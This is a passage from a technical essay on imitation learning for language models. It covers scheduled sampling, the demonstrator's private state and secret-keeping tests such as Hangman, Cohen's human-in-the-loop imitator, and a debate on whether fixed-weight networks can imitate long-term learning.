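The average gain of 0.027 is small, but it combines the benefit of removing wrong guesses with the harm of removing correct partial results and useful questions. Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done well with the whole instruction and worse with the pieces. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure probably overstates the harm from individual replies, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation. On pass/fail tasks, a failed conversation also can't get worse, so any replacement that changed the outcome would count as an improvement.

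These results fit what Huang, Choshen and colleagues found in real conversations, where models could often do without their own earlier replies but needed the user's messages. So a developer might hide or shorten the model's replies and keep the rest of the history. In the earlier meeting example, however, the model chose Tuesday in its own reply, so hiding that reply would remove the choice from the history.

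### A cure that makes the model ignore the past

Another approach is to let the model practise on its own mistakes during training. In 2015 Bengio and colleagues proposed a way to do this called *scheduled sampling*, which contributed to the winning entry in that year's MSCOCO image-captioning competition. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, describes the procedure. For each word of a training sentence:

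1. The model reads the words so far and gives a probability to every possible next word. Its penalty is the log loss for the real next word.

2. A biased coin decides what goes into the text that the model reads from then on. With probability k it is the real word, and otherwise it is a word that the model draws from its own probabilities.

At the start of training, k is 1, so the model reads only real text. The trainer gradually lowers k towards 0, where the model reads only its own words, as it will in use. But in step 1 the right answer is always the next word of the original sentence, even when the model has been reading its own words instead.

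The Leeds and York population shows what goes wrong. Suppose that each training conversation asks twice where the person lives, and that k has reached 0. Of 100 conversations, 70 are with people from Leeds. In 21 of these, the model's own first answer is "York", but the real second answer is still "Leeds". The model's first answer is also "York" in 9 of the 30 conversations with people from York. So the first answer is "York" in 30 conversations, and in 21 of them, or 70%, the right second answer is "Leeds". When the first answer is "Leeds", the right second answer is "Leeds" in 49 of 70 conversations, which is also 70%. The first answer therefore gives no information about the second, and the model does best to ignore it.

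Huszár proves this for any sequence of two symbols. If the model reads a first symbol z that it drew itself, the second symbol comes from a real sequence whose first symbol the model never sees. Its best prediction is then P(x_2), the overall distribution of second symbols, whatever z is. When k is between 0 and 1 and the model's first symbols have the right distribution, the best prediction is a mixture:

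k × P(x_2 | x_1 = z) + (1 − k) × P(x_2)

With k at one half, the optimal model answers "Leeds" after "Leeds" with probability 0.85, even though real people from Leeds always gave that answer. As k falls to 0, the optimum becomes the product of the marginal distributions. Huszár suggests that for longer sequences the method pushes a model towards learning which symbols are common at each position and ignoring what came before. That amounts to per-query imitation with the turn number as an extra input. Mistakes in the record can't affect such a model, but it contradicts itself about where it lives as often as any per-query imitator.

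Scheduled sampling evidently didn't go this far in practice, since a model trained with it produced winning captions. Huszár guesses that training stopped well before the optimum. *Professor Forcing* (2016), which presents a rival method, accepts his objection but notes that scheduled sampling is closely related to DAgger. The important difference is that DAgger gets new answers from the expert, whereas scheduled sampling reuses what someone said in a different conversation.

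Huszár also doubted that exposure bias was the main problem. Log loss penalises a model heavily for ruling out something that people say, but very little for giving a small probability to things they never say. If a model gives 1% of its probability to nonsense at every word, its loss rises by only about 0.01 per word, yet 63% of its hundred-word texts will contain some nonsense. He argued that training should instead penalise outputs that the demonstrator would be unlikely to produce, though he could offer only an approximate way to do this. Reducing first mistakes would help both imitators that use the full history and those that use only the current input.

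### What would settle the dispute

None of these experiments compared the models with people who had the same mistakes in their record. Sinha and colleagues remark that people usually get better at a task with practice, but they did not test people on the running-total task. Several hundred volunteers could do that task with all their earlier answers on screen. The software would quietly change some of those answers for a random half of the volunteers.

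The volunteers with unaltered answers would show how often people err after their own mistakes, which is the target for a full-history imitator. The other half would show how people respond to mistakes that are not evidence of their ability, which is closer to the position of an imitator that treats its outputs as interventions. The researchers would then train an imitator on some of the unaltered records and plant the same errors in its history. Suppose that at turn 100 people get 3% of totals wrong with a clean record and 4% with planted errors, while the imitator gets 3% and 12% wrong. One point of the imitator's nine-point rise would match the rise in people's errors, and the other eight would be a failure to imitate them. If people also reached 12%, the imitator would be faithful, and a developer who wanted fewer errors would need a method other than imitation.

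If there were a gap, the next step would be to train the imitator on what the second group did after the changes. If that closed the gap, the cause would be the situations missing from the original training data, and full-history imitation would need better data rather than a shorter memory. If the gap stayed open, the case for hiding part of the record would be stronger. The volunteers and the imitator should also do a task in which later turns depend on something agreed earlier, because a running-total task would not show the harm of forgetting earlier turns.

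## What a transcript leaves out: private thought, memory and learning

The volunteers in that experiment would do their sums in their heads, and the record would contain only their totals. Even the full history therefore lacks part of what produced the demonstrator's answers. It also lacks her mood, her intentions and anything she has learned away from the keyboard.

Let u_t be the demonstrator's *private state* at turn t, meaning everything about her that affects her next output but isn't in the record. Her own probabilities are P(y_t | h_t, x_t, u_t). The imitator doesn't receive u_t, so its target is

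P(y_t | h_t, x_t) = sum over all private states u of P(u | h_t, x_t) × P(y_t | h_t, x_t, u)

The imitator averages over the states the person might be in, giving more weight to those that fit the conversation so far. Suppose it is imitating a shop assistant, and a customer asks for a discount. Given the conversation so far, there is a 60% chance that the assistant is in a good mood, in which case she agrees 90% of the time. Otherwise she agrees 20% of the time. The imitator therefore agrees with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If it agrees, the probability that she is in a good mood rises to 87%, and the imitator agrees to a second, similar request with probability 0.81.

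Within a single conversation, this averaging loses nothing as long as her private state affects the other side only through what she says. A mood meets this condition, as does a number someone is thinking of. The expert in the box game didn't meet it, because what he privately knew also determined what was in the box.

### A number that nobody chose

A player thinks of a whole number from 1 to 4, each equally likely, and answers truthfully. The partner asks whether the number is odd, then whether it is above 2, and then what it is.

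| Number | "Odd?" | "Above 2?" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | 1/4 |
| 2 | no | no | 1/4 |
| 3 | yes | yes | 1/4 |
| 4 | no | yes | 1/4 |

An exact full-history imitator never has to choose a number. It answers yes to the first question with probability 1/2. If it said yes, only 1 and 3 fit, so it answers yes to the second question with probability 1/2. After two yeses, only 3 is left, so it names 3. Each of the four possible transcripts has probability 1/4, as with the real player, so no partner can tell the two apart by asking questions.

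The partner could tell them apart by saving the conversation after the first answer, asking "Above 2?", then returning to the saved point and asking again. A player who is thinking of 3 says yes every time, but the imitator makes a new random choice each time. Over ten attempts, the imitator's answers all agree with probability 2 × (1/2)^10, or about 0.2%.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues made this point about language models in 2023, using the game of Twenty Questions. If a user regenerates the model's final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

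Nobody can rewind a real person, and full-history imitation guarantees a match only for conversations that run once. But developers often copy and restart software. In strong HCH, Hugh can send several questions to the same saved version of an imitated Hugh. If that version has mentioned a plan without describing it, each reply may describe a different plan. A developer could prevent this by having the imitator choose a plan at the start and store it where the partner can't see it, so that it gives the same answer after every rewind.

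### Hangman without a word

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about agents without such a store. The theorem covers tasks in which an agent must choose a secret at the start and then follow a fixed rule that depends on it, as a Hangman host does with a secret word. An agent whose replies depend only on the visible conversation can't guarantee both that more than one secret remains possible until the end and that every reply fits a secret fixed in advance. Suppose two words still fit, and a guess of the letter E requires a different reply for each. The agent has the same probabilities for its reply whichever word is the secret, so it can't be certain to reply correctly in both cases.

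The proof assumes that one of the words is already the secret when the guess arrives. In the number game, the imitator has no secret at that point, yet its answers are always consistent with some number, and that number isn't settled until the partner has asked enough questions. The theorem therefore rules out keeping a secret, but not producing the same transcripts as someone who keeps one.

To test real models, Baldelli and colleagues have a program play Hangman with a model for some turns and then copy the conversation several times. In one copy, the program asks for the secret word. In each of the others, it asks whether the secret is a particular word that fits the game so far. The model passes if it answers yes to the word it revealed and no to all the rest. Baldelli and colleagues report that standard chat models failed regardless of size, as did systems that store facts from the conversation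 and look them up later. Models were consistent when they had a private memory that they updated every turn and that the other player couldn't see.

A model that perfectly imitated people playing the number game would usually fail the test too. After "odd", it passes only if it confirms the number it revealed and denies the other, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. With ten equally likely candidates, the probability is below 4%.

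Baldelli and colleagues also ran the test on a model that plays a patient with an undisclosed illness so that a medical student can practise diagnosis. They warn that the exercise may be flawed without the student noticing. But if the model imitated patients exactly, each single interview would still be as coherent as a real one. The student would be misled if the model's answers fitted no illness, and that can happen without anyone rewinding the conversation.

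Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, ran two tests that an exact imitator of honest players would pass. In the first, they asked a model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. Once the model confirmed that it had chosen one, they asked whether the number was 1. In separate conversations they asked about 2, 3 and so on, with 200 conversations for each number. For honest players, the ten rates of "yes" should add up to 1, whichever numbers they favour, because each player has exactly one number. The same holds for an imitator that never chose a number, as long as its probabilities of answering "yes" match theirs.

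Seven of the 17 models never answered yes, so their rates added up to 0. The total was 0.205 for o3-mini and 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, both of which reason before they answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that models answer no because any particular guess is probably wrong. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to the right total, at 1.085, with most of its yeses for the number 7. This was apparently luck, since its total rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

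In the second test, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other objects, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. A run failed once no object on the researchers' list fitted all the answers. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini, which failed all 200 of its runs, after about 41 questions on average.

| What GPT-4o received besides the conversation | Runs without a contradiction | Average questions before a contradiction |
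|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5% | 74.6 |
| The correct rankings of the objects by size, weight and so on | 3.0% | 55.3 |
| The name of its object at every step | 21.0% | 68.3 |
| Both | 27.5% | 87.8 |

In tests by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4o contradicted itself in 72.5% of runs even when the object and the rankings were both in its input. It had nothing left to keep in mind, so most of these failures must have another cause, such as careless comparisons. The result doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion that the main difficulty is keeping a secret in mind. The models tested also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to models of late 2026.

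A private memory would fix the failures that come from rewinding, but training the imitator to write private notes that resemble a person's thoughts would require a record of those thoughts. Recordings of people playing Hangman don't include the word they have in mind until the game ends. A developer would need people to write down their thoughts as they play, which might change how they play.

### A demonstrator who is called in now and then

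How much the demonstrator privately remembers also depends on how the developer collects the data. Michael Cohen's imitator calls in a human demonstrator when it is unsure. In the 2019 comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, a commenter asked how a person could train it to write a program. The imitator may have written most of the code before it calls her in, so she has to read the log, work out what the code was meant to do and continue from there.

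The imitator learns from what she does on these occasions, so it learns to behave like someone who has just arrived. The commenter concluded that a perfect imitation would act like a person who has amnesia between steps but can review her earlier actions and leave herself notes. Cohen agreed, but added that one step could be a large piece of the program, so she wouldn't have to start afresh after every character. The commenter still expected her to program less well than someone with a normal memory.

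Cohen had already given up another hope for the design, that it could learn new skills from a textbook. An imitator may run much faster than people, so the people who supply the data can't read everything it has read. If it asks someone for a demonstration after reading 300 pages, she hasn't studied those pages and can't show it how a person who had would answer. Cohen thought the imitator could still perform well on other tasks even if she had time to review only the last hundred or so steps.

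Two imitators can therefore receive the same history and have different targets. If the data come from programmers who wrote whole programs alone, the target at step 500 is someone who remembers writing step 499. If the data come from people brought in at arbitrary steps, the target is someone who has only read step 499. P(y_t | h_t, x_t, u_t) can be the same in both cases, but the weights P(u | h_t, x_t) differ. A developer who wants "what the person would do, given the history" could mean either target.

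The woman in Cohen's design doesn't have complete amnesia either, because she remembers the steps at which the imitator called her in. If it calls her in at step 500 and again at step 501, she will still have in mind the idea she was working on at step 500. The imitator's models of her will predict her badly if they represent her as someone who has only read the log.

Cohen replied that the models could account for this. If the imitator calls her once in a thousand steps, they would assign a probability of roughly 1 in 1,000 to her remembering the previous step. The commenter objected that the list also includes a model in which she always remembers the previous step. If the imitator called her twice in a row, that model would predict her very well and its weight would jump. Since the imitator calls her when the expected information gain is high, it might then call her at every step. The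 commenter hadn't worked this out formally, but suggested a simple fix, adding to the models' input whether a human had chosen the last output. Cohen thought this would work, and that the input might as well include who had chosen every earlier output.

Labels of this kind identify the steps she can remember, but the imitator still has to infer what she was thinking at the time. They also leave a gap in the theory, because someone who remembers her own choices but has only read about the imitator's may respond differently depending on who made a choice, and so doesn't meet the fairness condition in Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's main theorem. The imitator could avoid this by calling in a different person every time, but it would then always be imitating someone new to the task.

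### Learning over months

A person who spends a year on a subject thinks differently by the end, and this change is also part of her private state. Some of the change comes from events outside the record, such as a book she read on holiday, and an imitator can only average over the possible events until her answers reveal what happened. The rest comes from the recorded work, so by the twelfth month an exact full-history imitator would have to answer as someone who had learned from the previous eleven.

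In an online debate in 2026, sceptics argued that present-day language models can't imitate how a person learns, and that training them to imitate people won't change this. They accepted that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do it, but doubted that a network could if its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed during use. A person's brain changes as she learns, but such a network can respond to a growing history only through its *activations*, the temporary results it calculates as it reads.

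The sceptics compare this with a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, adjusting its weights over a million rounds. Suppose a second network learns to imitate recordings of the first, and its weights are then fixed. To keep improving beyond the point where the recordings stop, the second network would have to work out how millions of further adjustments would have changed the first. The sceptics see no practical way to do this without making the adjustments. But that would mean running the original learning algorithm, so the improvement would no longer come from the second network's imitation.

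The sceptics make the same distinction for people. A language model can imitate a man before and after a month of studying introductory category theory, because its training text includes plenty of writing by people who know the subject. They doubt that it could imitate how he would change over years spent building a field that nobody has written about yet.

The sceptics also propose a thought experiment. A developer trains a language model on text that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it. A user then puts several linear algebra textbooks in the model's input and asks it hard questions that the books don't answer. A person in this position would need weeks or months, but she would eventually answer them. The sceptics predict that the model would fail, however much it wrote while working on the questions.

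Their reason has to do with the order in which people learn concepts. A student has to know what a matrix is before she can understand matrix multiplication, and she has to understand that before she can understand eigenvectors. A language model processes each piece of text through a fixed number of successive layers, which limits how many steps can build on each other in a single pass. Normally, the understanding the model needs is already stored in its weights. Here it would have to reconstruct the whole subject from the textbooks within one pass, and again for every word it writes.

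Nobody in the debate knew of anyone who had run this experiment. It would be expensive, and removing "everything that depends on linear algebra" would remove a large part of modern science. A smaller version could remove a narrower subject and give the same textbooks to people who had never studied it.

### Notes, stored activations and longer chains of thought

The main reply is that a model can write down intermediate conclusions. Each word it writes becomes input to the first layer of the next pass, so the model can build on a result that took all the layers to compute. If a network has 100 layers and each word takes one pass, writing 1,000 words allows up to 100,000 steps that build on one another. A model could use some of those words to explain matrices to itself before it turns to eigenvectors.

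The sceptics answer that such notes are just another textbook. The model still has to understand them with the same weights, so if it can't understand a good textbook in one pass, it won't understand its own notes either. They compare it to a mathematician who sends her notebook back in time to herself as a beginner, who would still need weeks of study.

One defender thought the comparison underestimates what notes can do. Reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, and to look for another explanation when one doesn't help. He conceded that this might be messy and very inefficient, but said the human discovery of linear algebra was too.

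He also pointed to the model's stored activations. A language model keeps some of the results it computed for earlier words in a *KV cache*, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new word. It uses these results when processing later words, so the cache might act somewhat like updated weights. The sceptics replied that information in such a network never passes from a later layer to an earlier one. When the model processes a new word, its early layers can use only what the early layers computed for previous words, which contains little understanding of a new subject. The defender accepted this limit, but thought that written words could carry the later layers' results back to the first layer.

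Neither side has direct evidence about a subject as large as linear algebra. The limit on steps within one pass is real, and the defender didn't dispute it. The argument depends on how much understanding text can convey, and the amnesiac programmer faces a version of the same problem. Another participant asked whether intelligent adults who forgot everything after an hour might still invent almost anything by taking notes obsessively and improving their note-taking. Ought's relay players struggled with long notes, but they had no time to develop a better system.

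The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* is less pessimistic than the sceptics, but doesn't claim that notes are enough. It lists several partial remedies. Besides using notes and compressed caches, developers can train a model to answer without a text as it would with that text in its input, which moves what the model took from the text into its weights. All of these have limits, because a model has room for only so many notes and nobody can retrain it on every conversation. The essay suggests that a combination may be enough and that cost may be the main obstacle. It also suggests that the sharp division between learning within a conversation and learning in the weights may have to go, since animals don't have one.

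The sceptics acknowledge that their argument no longer applies if developers update the weights during use. But the model would then learn by a rule its developers wrote, so even if it learned a great deal, nothing would ensure that it changed over a year as the demonstrator would have.

### Recordings of someone learning

Algorithm Distillation, which Laskin and colleagues published in 2022, tests whether a fixed network can imitate learning. They recorded programs learning tasks by trial and error, from their first attempts to their later successes, and trained a network to predict each action from what came before. On a new task of a similar kind, the network improved from one attempt to the next without any change to its weights, but only when its input was long enough.

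The imitator needs a long input because its training data combines different stages of the recorded program's learning. The program may encounter the same game position as a beginner and again as an expert. An imitator that sees only the position learns the average of beginner and expert play, and never improves on it. If it can also see several earlier attempts, it can tell how far the learning has progressed and choose an action slightly better than the last ones.

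The sceptics don't think this shows that the network learned how to learn. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour working out how to beat an opponent in a video game may then win within minutes, but she has learned the friend's solution, not his way of finding solutions. A network trained on recordings that include the later, successful part could likewise have learned only the solution.

This objection settled an argument about one of the newer tests. A defender cited a chart in which an imitator scored far above the program it had learned from. After looking closer, he agreed that the imitator had probably also trained on later recordings, where the program did much better, and that the chart left these out. He had more confidence in OmniRL, a network trained on a large collection of randomly generated tasks. By his account, it learned standard test tasks from outside that collection,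 though it didn't surpass good programs trained on each task separately. Another participant trained a small network to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines over 50 steps, and found that it kept learning until step 100. But this network carries a memory forward from step to step, unlike those in the sceptics' argument, and the strategy is far simpler than anything a person learns in a year.

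The sceptics suggest a better test. Researchers would stop recording the learning program well before it reaches its best play, train the imitator on those recordings, and let the imitator continue from there. If the imitator has learned how to improve, it should beat the highest recorded score by finding strategies that aren't in the recordings. A higher score alone wouldn't show this, because an imitator can also gain by repeating the program's best attempts more reliably than the program did. To check for this, the researchers could train a second imitator on the same attempts in random order, which would remove the record of improvement.
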